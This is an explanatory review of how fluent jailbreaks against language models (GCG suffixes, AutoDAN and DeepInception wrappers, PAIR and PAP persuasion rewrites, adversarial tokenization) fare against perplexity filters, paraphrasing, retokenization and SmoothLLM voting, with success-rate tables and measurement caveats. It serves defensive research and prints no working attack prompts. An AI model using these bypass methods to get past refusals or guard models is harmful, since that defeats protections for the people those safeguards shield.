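# How fluent jailbreaks fare against guard models, paraphrasing, retokenization and randomized smoothing

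## What fluent jailbreaks are and how defenses are tested against them

A fluent jailbreak is a prompt in ordinary, readable language that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and write a reply one token at a time. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with, for example, making a weapon or committing fraud. They often add software defenses that reword the prompt, run it several times, or check the prompt or the answer for harmful content.

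The resulting protection is uneven. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found no broadly effective jailbreak for two of the four flagship models they tested in July 2026, and a great many for the other two. Much of the research on defenses began with a different kind of attack, made of nonsense text, and the design of several of the best-known defenses still reflects this.

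### Refusal training and the gibberish suffix

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, even if the text is harmful. In refusal training, developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations and ratings of its answers so that it declines harmful requests but still helps with the rest. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried a small version of this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They observed that fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone soon yields a model that refuses everything, so they sampled harmful prompts only a fifth of the time. The training reduced the share of plainly worded harmful requests that Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered from 95% to 89%. With an attack string attached to the requests, the trained model still answered 95%.

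That string was a gibberish suffix, a run of odd tokens found by search and appended to a request to suppress refusal. The standard method is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated search guided by a model's internals, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Jain and colleagues tested a 20-token suffix on two lightly protected models. It raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5% to 79% on Vicuna-7B and from 31% to 96% on Guanaco-7B. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) measured an average success rate of 28% for GCG across ten open models, all running under a cautionary system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text).

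A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how improbable a prompt is as text and blocks prompts that score above a threshold. The score is PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)), where P is the probability of each of the n tokens given the ones before it. Jain and colleagues found that the filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts, which read as nonsense, but also flagged 6 to 9% of ordinary instructions. Readable text scores low whatever it asks for. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested such a filter at five thresholds on 100 jailbreaks from public sources, including role-play and invented scenarios, and the filter flagged none.

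### Where the harmful request ends up

Fluent attacks differ in what they do to the original request. If they leave it in plain words, a defense may only need to disrupt the surrounding text, because the model has learned to refuse such requests.

A readable suffix attack leaves the request in plain words and appends readable text. AdvPrompter and BEAST both work this way. AdvPrompter uses a language model fine-tuned to write the suffix.

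A wrapper attack places the unchanged request inside a longer readable scenario or set of instructions. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN generates these wrappers automatically, while many of the role-play prompts that circulate online are handwritten wrappers.

A rewriting attack rewords the request itself, usually with another language model. PAIR revises the wording based on the target's replies, TAP does the same along several branches at once, and PAP rewords the request using human persuasion techniques.

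A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation. Crescendo, for example, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves toward the harmful subject, so no single message has to contain the whole request.

Two groups published different methods under the name AutoDAN in 2023. Liu and colleagues' method evolves its text with a genetic algorithm and is the wrapper attack described above. Zhu and colleagues' method writes readable text to follow the request, which makes it a readable suffix attack. Boreiko and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' method, as did *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a structured survey, which the security field calls a "systematization of knowledge", and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026). A success rate for "AutoDAN" from any other test is hard to interpret without checking which paper the test cites.

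Papers also differ in how they classify attacks. In the layouts that Boreiko and colleagues give, PAIR replaces the request with a reworded one and has no suffix, while AutoDAN adds text before the request. These layouts don't support Pratap and colleagues' grouping of PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG as attacks that work through a compact, machine-made suffix. Because PAIR has no suffix, a defense that stops it has passed a different kind of test from one that stops GCG.

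Readability gets a prompt past a perplexity filter but doesn't by itself make the model answer. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, the fluent attacks did worse than GCG even with no filter in place, with average success rates of 22% for AutoDAN, 13% for PAIR and 10% for BEAST. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found PAP the most successful of eight attacks, including GCG, at 52.7% when a language model judged the answers. They used only 50 requests and three small models, and the two studies used different judges and numbers of attempts, so the figures don't establish how dangerous fluent attacks are as a class.

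### Defenses on the path from prompt to answer

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort defenses by when they act, from filters on the incoming prompt to filters on the finished answer. Some categories cover defenses that change the model itself or its standing instructions. Defenses added around an unchanged model act at four points.

| Position | What happens there | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | A second model rewords the prompt before the target model answers it | Paraphrase defense |
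| Change the prompt | The same text reaches the model split into different, usually smaller, tokens | Retokenization |
| Run several copies | The model answers several randomly altered copies, and a vote combines the results | Randomized smoothing |
| Classify the prompt | A separate classifier labels the prompt safe or unsafe | Guard model |
| Classify the answer | A separate classifier labels the answer, often together with the prompt | Guard model |

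Defenses in the first two positions mostly rely on the target model's own refusals. A faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful, so paraphrasing helps only if the target or the paraphrasing model refuses it. Voting over altered copies of the prompt likewise works only if the attack fails on most of them. A guard model makes a separate decision about content. Placing it after the answer helps when the prompt looks innocent, because a successful jailbreak still has to produce a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues point out that this adds delay, since the check has to wait for the model's response.

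Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guard model allows the prompt (or the answer) and the target model's answer fulfills the harmful goal. A prompt can be so vague that it gets past the guard but draws a useless reply from the model. A guard can also flag a prompt that the model would have refused anyway. In both cases, the guard's score alone does not show how much safer the whole system has become.

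### What the numbers measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. Attackers usually get more than one try. Nguyen and colleagues write the common version as

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[at least one of up to K answers to request i counts as harmful],

where n is the number of requests and the bracket is worth 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. It is a share of requests, not of answers, and K matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack itself.

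The judge is the keyword list, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. In the definition that Xu and colleagues use, it compares the answer with the original request, not with the attack prompt, which may be worded very differently. This matters for defenses that alter the prompt. If a paraphrase loses the harmful part and the model answers what remains, the attack has failed even though the model didn't refuse.

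Keyword lists get such cases wrong because they look only for stock phrases of refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the attack's success rate was 96.0% with a keyword list and 2.7% with a language model as judge. Of 50 answers they checked from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Boreiko and colleagues compared six better judges with human labels on 2,000 answers and found that accuracy ranged from 77% to 92%, with two of the judges missing 42% and 52% of the harmful answers. A judge that misses so many can make a defense look better than it is, and its error rate may differ between plain answers and answers written as fiction.

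Classifiers have two measures of their own. The detection rate is the share of attack prompts, or of the answers to them, that a classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Either measure is not very useful without the other, since a classifier that flags everything detects every attack. Some studies report the share of attacks that the classifier doesn't flag, which Wang and colleagues call the pass guardrail rate.

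Finally, test results depend on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attack is designed or searched for with the defense in place, which makes it a harder test than replaying prompts prepared against the undefended model. Jain and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows every part of the defense, from a gray-box attacker, who can't inspect key parts such as the filtering model. They considered the gray-box attacker more realistic for commercial systems. The date of a test also matters, as results for perplexity filters show. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that their GCG search became much less effective when it also had to keep perplexity low. Boreiko and colleagues, using better-adapted searches and their own perplexity filter, saw GCG's average success rate fall only from 28% to 24%.

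### The comparison with plain requests

A fall in ASR is hard to interpret without the no-attack rate, which is the share of the same harmful requests that the model answers when they are asked plainly.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests when a tester asks them plainly, 80 when the tester uses an attack, and 30 when the same attack faces a defense. The attack added 50 percentage points to the success rate, and the defense removed all 50. The remaining 30 come from gaps in the model's refusal training. Without the no-attack rate, a reader could see the final 30% and think the defense weak, or see the drop from 80% to 30% and overestimate the gain in safety. If the no-attack rate had been 2%, the same drop would have left 28 points of the attack's effect in place.

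Real tests include both extremes. In the tests of Jain and colleagues, Alpaca-7B, before the extra refusal training, answered 95% of plain requests and 96% of those with a GCG suffix, so the attack added only one percentage point for a defense to remove. In contrast, four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues ran in 2026 refused all 100 single-turn jailbreaks with no defense present, so no defense could have improved the result. (Their "baseline" is this undefended rate under attack, not the rate without an attack.) Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that current models resist plain harmful requests better than the models on which researchers first tried most defenses, so ASR under a defense can mislead, and what counts is the gain beyond the model's own refusals.

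The two rates also have to come from the same number of attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues took one answer from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 plain requests, a language-model judge found no harmful answers. When they took 100 answers to each, at an ordinary randomness setting, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Their own informal reading put the share at about 42%. An attack that uses dozens of tries will therefore look stronger than it is when compared with a plain request tried once. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this mismatch to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Adding more patients would not fix the comparison, because the two figures estimate different things.

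The no-attack rate also gives a clue to how a defense works. If a defense only disrupts the text the attacker added, the model is left with the plain request, and ASR should be close to the no-attack rate. If ASR is well below that rate, the defense is either responding to the harmful request itself or blocking prompts indiscriminately. A high false positive rate would reveal indiscriminate blocking.

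A defense may work because attack text is odd or because of what the text asks for. Testing with GCG alone can't distinguish between these, because its gibberish suffix is improbable as text, sits in one place and is attached to a request in plain words, and a defense might rely on any of these three properties. Readable suffix attacks remove only the first. Pratap and colleagues adopt a stricter definition of a "semantic" jailbreak, which requires the prompt to have the perplexity of ordinary text and no compact part whose removal would neutralize it. A readable suffix can meet the first condition but fail the second, which is why a defense may do well against AdvPrompter but do little against PAIR.

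## Paraphrasing and retokenizing the prompt

Paraphrasing and retokenization each alter the prompt once before it reaches the unchanged target model. Paraphrasing rewords the prompt while trying to keep its meaning. Retokenization keeps every character and changes only the tokens the model receives. Jain and colleagues proposed both in 2023 as defenses against gibberish suffixes. How well they work against a fluent jailbreak depends on how much the attack relies on its exact wording rather than its meaning.

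### How a paraphrase defense works

The second model, the paraphraser, receives the user's prompt with an instruction to reword it, and the target model receives and answers only the reworded version. If the paraphraser refuses to reword a harmful prompt, the target receives nothing, so a successful attack has to get through both models.

The paraphrasing defense comes from image recognition, where some defenses pass each image through a generative model that redraws it. Jain and colleagues wanted a paraphraser that would preserve the meaning of ordinary instructions but fail to reproduce a string of odd tokens. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, with a one-line instruction and a limit of 100 tokens on the paraphrase. That limit is ample for a one-sentence request but would cut short a role-play prompt of several hundred words.

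### Paraphrasing against gibberish suffixes

Jain and colleagues tested the defense on GCG suffixes and also measured each model's no-attack rate.

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, paraphrased | No-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna, the suffix had raised the success rate by 74 percentage points, and paraphrasing removed the entire increase without turning any failed attack into a successful one. On Guanaco, paraphrasing removed 63 of the 65 points the suffix had added. On Alpaca, the success rate was still 88% after paraphrasing, but the suffix had added only one point there.

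Paraphrasing lowered Alpaca's attack success rate below its no-attack rate, which removing the suffix can't explain. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the paraphraser, which sometimes detected that a request was harmful and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase.

Paraphrasing left the attack about as effective as a plain request. A good paraphrase preserves meaning but not exact wording, so it keeps the request and removes the gibberish suffix, which works through a particular sequence of tokens.

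Wrapper and rewriting attacks should mostly survive paraphrasing, because a competent paraphraser will preserve the scenario or argument. A readable suffix may or may not survive, depending on whether the target model responds to its exact wording or its meaning.

Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser can get it to reproduce a gibberish string unchanged, although they expected this to be hard when the paraphraser's internals are secret. An attacker whose prompt works through its meaning doesn't need to do this.

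### Persuasion survives rewording

Persuasive prompts are hard to defend against this way. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrasing, retokenization and two kinds of summarizing against PAP, their own rewriting attack. They used 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer the highest harm score. For each request, the attack could run through 40 persuasion techniques up to ten times. The last column gives GPT-4's score on MT-bench, a test of ordinary helpfulness marked out of 10.

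| Defense | Llama 2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MT-bench, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenization | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rates, but they remained high. The 60% that remained on GPT-4 is higher than any of the other four attacks in the paper achieved on that model with no defense (PAIR came closest, at 54%). In a separate test by the same group, GPT-3.5 blocked plain harmful requests across 14 categories, so the attack probably accounts for most of the 58% success rate that remained on that model.

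Both defenses protected Llama 2 better than the GPT models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this may be because the GPT models better understand altered text, including the persuasion in it. These models date from 2023, and the attack prompts came from a search against undefended models. Nobody had adjusted the prompts to get through a paraphraser.

### Wrappers, PAIR and the luck of the draw

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different defense that changes how the model picks its first few tokens, and compares it with paraphrasing and retokenization against several kinds of attack. The AutoDAN it tests is Liu and colleagues' wrapper attack. The paper also tests DeepInception, another wrapper attack, which places the request inside nested layers of fiction.

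Each cell below shows the percentage of Vicuna-7B's answers that contained no stock refusal phrase and, in parentheses, the average harm score that GPT-4 gave the answers, from 1 (harmless) to 5. The plain requests come from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

| Prompt | No defense | Paraphrase | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8% (1.34) | 14% (1.58) | 30% (1.58) |
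| GCG | 100% (4.70) | 20% (1.80) | 42% (1.58) |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 70% (3.32) | 76% (2.62) |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 26% (2.02) | 76% (3.76) |
| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 100% (3.60) | 100% (3.16) |

As predicted, paraphrasing was less effective against attacks that wrap the request in other text. It lowered the attack success rate by 80 percentage points for GCG but only 18 for AutoDAN. DeepInception's success rate did not fall, and its harm score barely changed, because rewording a story leaves the harmful request in it.

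PAIR, a rewriting attack, did not perform as predicted. Paraphrasing its prompts cut its success rate from 88% to 26%, while retokenizing them, which leaves the wording unchanged, only cut it to 76%. The attack's success evidently depended partly on how the prompts were phrased.

One plausible reason is that PAIR keeps revising a prompt until a version works on the target, so its final version succeeds partly by luck. Suppose a model would answer half of all possible wordings of a disguised request. A search that stops at the first success always ends on one of those wordings, so the attack succeeds 100% of the time. A faithful paraphrase is effectively a new random wording, so it works half the time. The defense cuts the success rate from 100% to 50% without recognizing the request or removing the disguise.

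Such a drop gives weak protection if the attacker can try again. Jain and colleagues ran their paraphraser at a randomness setting that lets the wording vary between runs. In the hypothetical case above, if each rewording is an independent draw, sending the same prompt five times would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of succeeding at least once. A test that paraphrases each prompt only once would not measure this effect of repeated attempts.

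The attacks succeeded less often on Llama 2-7B. With no defense, Xu, Jiang and colleagues recorded success rates of 32% for GCG, 18% for PAIR, 10% for DeepInception and 2% for AutoDAN. Paraphrasing reduced GCG's rate to 4%, but PAIR's only to 12% and DeepInception's to 8%. The differences for the fluent attacks are too small to be strong evidence, though they are consistent with the results for the wrappers on Vicuna.

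### Later tests of paraphrasing

*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a new attack, but it also tests paraphrasing against several older ones. The tests used a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 100 requests from AdvBench and a dedicated classifier as judge. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 24% to 15%, PAIR's from 66% to 38%, and that of AdvPrompter, a readable suffix attack, from 58% to 40%. Each of the eight attacks compared lost between a quarter and a little under half of its success rate.

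These results vary much less across attacks than those on Vicuna, where paraphrasing nearly eliminated GCG's advantage but did not affect DeepInception. The comparison doesn't include plain requests, so it's unclear how much of GCG's remaining 15% was due to the suffix.

At least on this model, a readable suffix can survive a paraphraser that removes most of a gibberish one. GCG and AdvPrompter both append text to an unchanged request. If paraphrasing had stripped out both suffixes, only the plain requests would have remained, and the two success rates should have been about equal. They were 15% for GCG and 40% for AdvPrompter. Unless the gibberish suffixes lowered GCG's rate, about 25 points of AdvPrompter's rate came from suffixes that still worked after paraphrasing.

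In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrasing against an attack that deliberately makes a request obscure, using seven target models and two paraphrasers, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They judged answers by keyword, and three human raters agreed with the results in about 95 to 97% of the cases they checked.

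| Target | No defense | Paraphrased by ChatGPT | Paraphrased by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 69% | 74% |
| Llama 2-7B | 84% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 2-70B | 75% | 24% | 28% |
| Llama 3-8B | 52% | 15% | 13% |
| Llama 3-70B | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 29% | 30% | 18% |

Huang, Tang and colleagues write that the success rate fell on every model, but their figures include two small rises, both with ChatGPT as the paraphraser. GPT-4 was the better paraphraser for four targets and the worse one for three, so a stronger paraphraser brought no clear advantage. The paper also gives two versions of the paraphraser's instruction, one asking for an ordinary paraphrase and the other for a more obscure text, which would be the attack's own procedure. The second is probably a slip, but it makes the numbers less certain.

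There is less evidence on 2026 models. Pratap and colleagues say that semantic jailbreaks survive paraphrasing, but in their 2026 audit they tested paraphrasing only in a scheme that votes over several reworded copies of the prompt.

### Why the success rate falls

A paraphrase defense can lower an attack's success rate because the paraphraser refuses, makes the harmful request easier to recognize, or garbles the request. Published success rates don't separate these causes, even though they lead to very different expectations about how well the defense will work against the next attack.

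A paraphraser that refuses a prompt is acting as a guard model, though nobody has measured it as one. In Jain and colleagues' test, where the harmful request was in plain words, such refusals explain why the success rate on Alpaca fell seven points below the no-attack rate. Fluent attacks contain less that would trigger a refusal. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts in public circulation, used ChatGPT to reword them, and ChatGPT refused fewer than 1% of the time. A paraphraser trained much like the target will often fail to recognize the same attacks.

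Exposing the request is the most useful of the three effects. If the paraphrase removes the disguise, the target receives a request it has learned to refuse. Huang, Tang and colleagues believe this happened in their test, because the paraphrases were less obscure and easier to understand than the originals. But an ordinary paraphraser isn't instructed to remove a disguise. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the paraphrase reworded an emotional appeal sentence by sentence but preserved the appeal, and GPT-4 still gave a harmful answer.

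Rewording can also help the attack. In *Do Anything Now*, the most effective of the circulating prompts succeeded 48% of the time against a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5. Rewording by a language model raised the rate to 69% with one instruction and 71% with another, and translation into Chinese and back raised it to 60%. The paper describes this as a weakness in an undisclosed safeguard. The safeguard may respond to the wording of well-known prompts, which a paraphrase changes. A paraphrase defense in front of a model with such a safeguard would make these attacks more likely to succeed.

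If the paraphrase garbles the request, the target may answer a vaguer or different question, which is wrongly counted as a successful attack when answers are scored by a keyword list. In the *SafeDecoding* results, 42% of Vicuna's answers to retokenized GCG prompts contained no refusal phrase, but the average harm score across all answers was 1.58 out of 5. If the other 58% each scored 1, the apparent successes averaged about 2.4, so many of them can't have been much use to an attacker.

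The keyword list also made errors in the other direction, counting some harmful answers as refusals because they contained a refusal phrase. With no defense, it counted 12% of the answers to AutoDAN as refusals. If those had all been harmless, the average harm score could not have exceeded 4.52, even if every other answer had scored the maximum. The actual average was 4.92.

A tester could separate the three effects by saving the paraphrases, counting the paraphraser's refusals, and having a human reader check whether the request and the disguise each survive. Running plain harmful requests and harmless ones through the same paraphraser would show how much the defense changes the model's responses when there is no attack.

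### Summaries expose more than paraphrases

If paraphrasing helps by exposing the request, the second model should be told to extract that request directly. Zeng and colleagues tried this by replacing the paraphraser with a summarizer that outputs only the core request. In the emotional-appeal example, the summary was a single plain sentence, and GPT-4 refused it.

One version instructed GPT-4 to find the core request. It reduced PAP's success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 46%, compared with 60% under paraphrasing. The other version used a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them. The training data also included ordinary instructions so that the model wouldn't find a harmful request in every prompt. This version reduced the rate to 2%.

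The fine-tuned summarizer had a large advantage because its training data came from the attack it then faced, but it also worked against other attacks. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 54% to 6% with the fine-tuned summarizer, and to 20% with the summarizer without fine-tuning. Both results come from prompts that weren't written to mislead a summarizer.

The summarizers also damaged ordinary use the most, with MT-bench scores of about 6.6, against 8.97 without a defense. This isn't surprising, since a summary drops details that users often need in the answer. Zeng and colleagues also tried leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a standing instruction telling the model to resist persuasion. PAP's success rate fell to 38% on GPT-4 and 12% on GPT-3.5, while GPT-4's MT-bench score was 8.85. At least on these two models and this attack, the instruction gave more protection than paraphrasing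 and did much less damage to ordinary use.

### What paraphrasing costs

Every harmless prompt also goes through the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues measured the effect with AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. Performance dropped by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% on Guanaco. The paraphraser occasionally answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected the losses would be worse for prompts that teach a task by example.

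Xu, Jiang and colleagues found similar losses on MT-bench, where paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score from 6.70 to 5.76 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 5.52. It also raised the average generation time per token to 1.80 times normal on Vicuna and 2.15 times normal on Llama 2.

Part of the delay from paraphrasing is unavoidable, because the main model can't start until it has the paraphrase. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on protecting Google's Gemini models from instructions hidden in material they read, points out that a classifier can run at the same time as the main model, with the system discarding the answer if the classifier flags a problem.

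Jain and colleagues thought it most realistic to paraphrase only the prompts that a detector had flagged. A false alarm would then make the answer somewhat worse instead of blocking it. This makes sense for gibberish suffixes, but if the detector is a perplexity filter, a fluent jailbreak will usually pass it and reach the target model in its original wording.

### How retokenization works

Many language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build one, a developer starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges it into a new token. Repeating this thousands of times produces an ordered list of merges. The tokenizer then splits new text into characters and applies the merges in that order until no more apply.

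Take the word "studying", and suppose that the list contains merges that build "study" and "ing" and a last one that joins them. The tokenizer normally produces one token. If it skips some merges, the same eight letters reach the model differently:

| Merges skipped | Tokens |
|---|---|
| None | studying |
| The last one | study + ing |
| The last one and the one that completes "study" | stu + dy + ing |
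| Most of them | st + u + d + y + in + g |
| All of them | s + t + u + d + y + i + n + g |

BPE-dropout retokenizes a prompt by randomly skipping each merge with probability p, so p = 0 gives the normal tokens and p = 1 gives single characters. Jain and colleagues guessed that a gibberish suffix relies on a specific combination of tokens, so breaking those tokens apart would stop it from working while leaving ordinary text understandable. Retokenizing also makes the prompt longer, since the same text takes up more tokens.

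As a rough estimate, if a token takes two merges to build and stays whole only when both go through, its chance of surviving at p = 0.4 is 0.6², or 36%. The chance that all the tokens in a 20-token suffix survive is then 0.36²⁰, about one in a billion. If GCG suffixes worked only with their exact tokens, dropout at this level would eliminate the attack.

### Retokenization against GCG

Jain and colleagues tried several values of p and found that 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. These are their results with p = 0.4, averaged over four runs because the splits are random.

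| Model | GCG, normal tokens | GCG, dropout 0.4 | No-attack rate, normal tokens | No-attack rate, dropout 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

On Vicuna, the suffix still added 41 points after retokenization, whereas it added nothing after paraphrasing. Retokenization splits the tokens but keeps every character of the suffix, and evidently a damaged suffix often still works. Falcon answered more requests without the suffix than with it, so the defense had no advantage to remove.

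Ordinary answers also got worse. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.41 to 47.64 and Guanaco's from 53.23 to 48.94. But retokenization is fast, adding only 3 to 4% to the generation time per token in the *SafeDecoding* tests.

### Split tokens and weaker refusals

Retokenization modestly reduced GCG's success but, more awkwardly, it also made Vicuna answer more harmful requests when there was no attack, raising the rate from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues read some of the answers to check that they were coherent, and concluded that the models refused normally tokenized requests well but unusually tokenized ones less well. They suggested fine-tuning with BPE-dropout so that a model would learn to refuse both.

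Xu, Jiang and colleagues saw a larger rise on Vicuna, from 8% to 30% for plain AdvBench requests and from 17% to 33% for a second collection. The average harm scores also rose, by 0.24 and 0.16 points, so some of the extra answers were harmful. On Llama 2, retokenization raised DeepInception's success rate from 10% to 40% by the keyword measure, but its harm score fell from 1.18 to 1.16. Most of that rise came from the model dropping its stock refusals without giving harmful answers.

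Splitting tokens does little to weaken a readable argument if the model can piece the words back together, because the argument works through its meaning. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, retokenization lowered PAP's success by only 16 points on GPT-4 but by 68 points on Llama 2-7B, perhaps partly because the smaller model had trouble following the text. The example prompt they print has spaces inside its words. If GPT-4 received that text, the defense changed the characters as well as the tokens, and the argument still worked.

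Later research suggests that many models can now easily recover the words. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks using tokenizations absent from their training. Instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance when the text was split randomly and up to 90.8% when it was split into single characters. The models treated the unusual tokens much like misspellings. Those without instruction tuning tended to imitate the apparent mistakes and produce nonsense, while the tuned models still answered fluently.

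Breaking text into characters even improved results on string manipulation and code understanding, by up to 14%. Retokenization should therefore reduce performance on ordinary prompts less today than it did on Vicuna and Guanaco in 2023. But it is also a weaker defense, because a model that reads split text well also reads a split jailbreak well. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models generally handled the unusual splits better, which fits the weak effect on GPT-4.

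A model may understand a request that has been tokenized unusually and still fail to refuse it. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) reports that unusual tokenizations of an unchanged harmful request can be enough to get past refusal training in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. This attack mainly concerns people who run a model themselves, because users of a hosted chat service normally send text, which the provider's tokenizer then splits. Retokenizing prompts as a defense would bring unusual tokens into the hosted service too. Random splits are less harmful than ones an attacker has chosen, but they still differ from the tokenization on which the model learned to refuse.

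How far this applies outside English is uncertain. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness differs greatly between languages, models and tasks. It relates these differences partly to how finely a tokenizer already splits a given language. It also disputes that stronger models are automatically more robust, which qualifies the trend in *Broken Tokens?*, and notes that researchers had demonstrated the effect on refusals only in English. A provider considering retokenization would therefore have to measure the no-attack rate with retokenization switched on, separately for each language it serves.

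## SmoothLLM: voting over randomly altered copies

Paraphrasing and retokenization rely on a single change to the prompt to break the attack. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote on the answers. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) designed it against gibberish suffixes such as GCG's and also tested it on PAIR, the rewriting attack. At its best settings, SmoothLLM brought GCG's success rate below 1%, but on two of the four models it only halved PAIR's.

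SmoothLLM is based on randomized smoothing, a method from image recognition in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the system returns the most common label. One can then prove that no change to the image below a certain size will alter that label. The proof doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because an attacker may rewrite the entire prompt, so SmoothLLM's guarantee instead depends on an assumption about how fragile the attack is.

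### How the vote works

1. The defense copies the prompt N times.
2. It changes q% of the characters in each copy. The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defense doesn't know where an attack sits or whether there is one.
3. The model answers every copy.
4. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the vote is "jailbreak". Otherwise, and also in a tie, it is "safe".
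6. The defense picks at random one of the answers whose label agrees with the vote and returns it.

There are three ways to change the characters. The examples alter 10% of a 30-character question, which is three characters.

| Alteration | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | | How does bread rise overnight? |
| Insert | Adds random characters at random places | Ho8w does brea%d rise overniKght? |
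| Swap | Replaces characters at random places | Hxw does br7ad rise over!ight? |
| Patch | Replaces a run of neighboring characters | How does bread rQ&7 overnight? |

If most copies still get a harmful answer, step 6 returns a harmful answer, even though the judge has labeled it as one. This is necessary with a keyword judge, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak, including every helpful answer to a harmless question. A system that withheld those answers would be useless. With a judge that could reliably tell harmful answers from harmless ones, the provider could block the harmful ones and skip the vote. In their tests, Robey and colleagues used a keyword list as the judge for GCG and Llama Guard, a guard model, as the judge for PAIR.

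### When voting helps

Let α be the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack. If the copies are independent, the number of copies that defeat it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N flips of a biased coin. The vote succeeds when at least half of them do:

P(defense succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

| α | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
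|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 15% | 5% |

Voting amplifies whatever a single alteration usually does, so it helps only when a single alteration usually breaks the attack. At α = 0.9, one altered copy fails to stop the attack one time in ten, and a vote over ten copies fails about once in 6,800. At α = 0.3, one copy stops the attack 30% of the time, ten copies stop it 15% of the time and twenty only 5%. Two copies still do better than one, because a tie counts as safe.

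Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, state this as a general condition for voting defenses. For the defense to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, they require α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N). With ten copies and a 95% target, this means α ≥ 0.89. The binomial sum already reaches 95% at about α = 0.70, although they call the bound tight.

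### The k-unstable assumption

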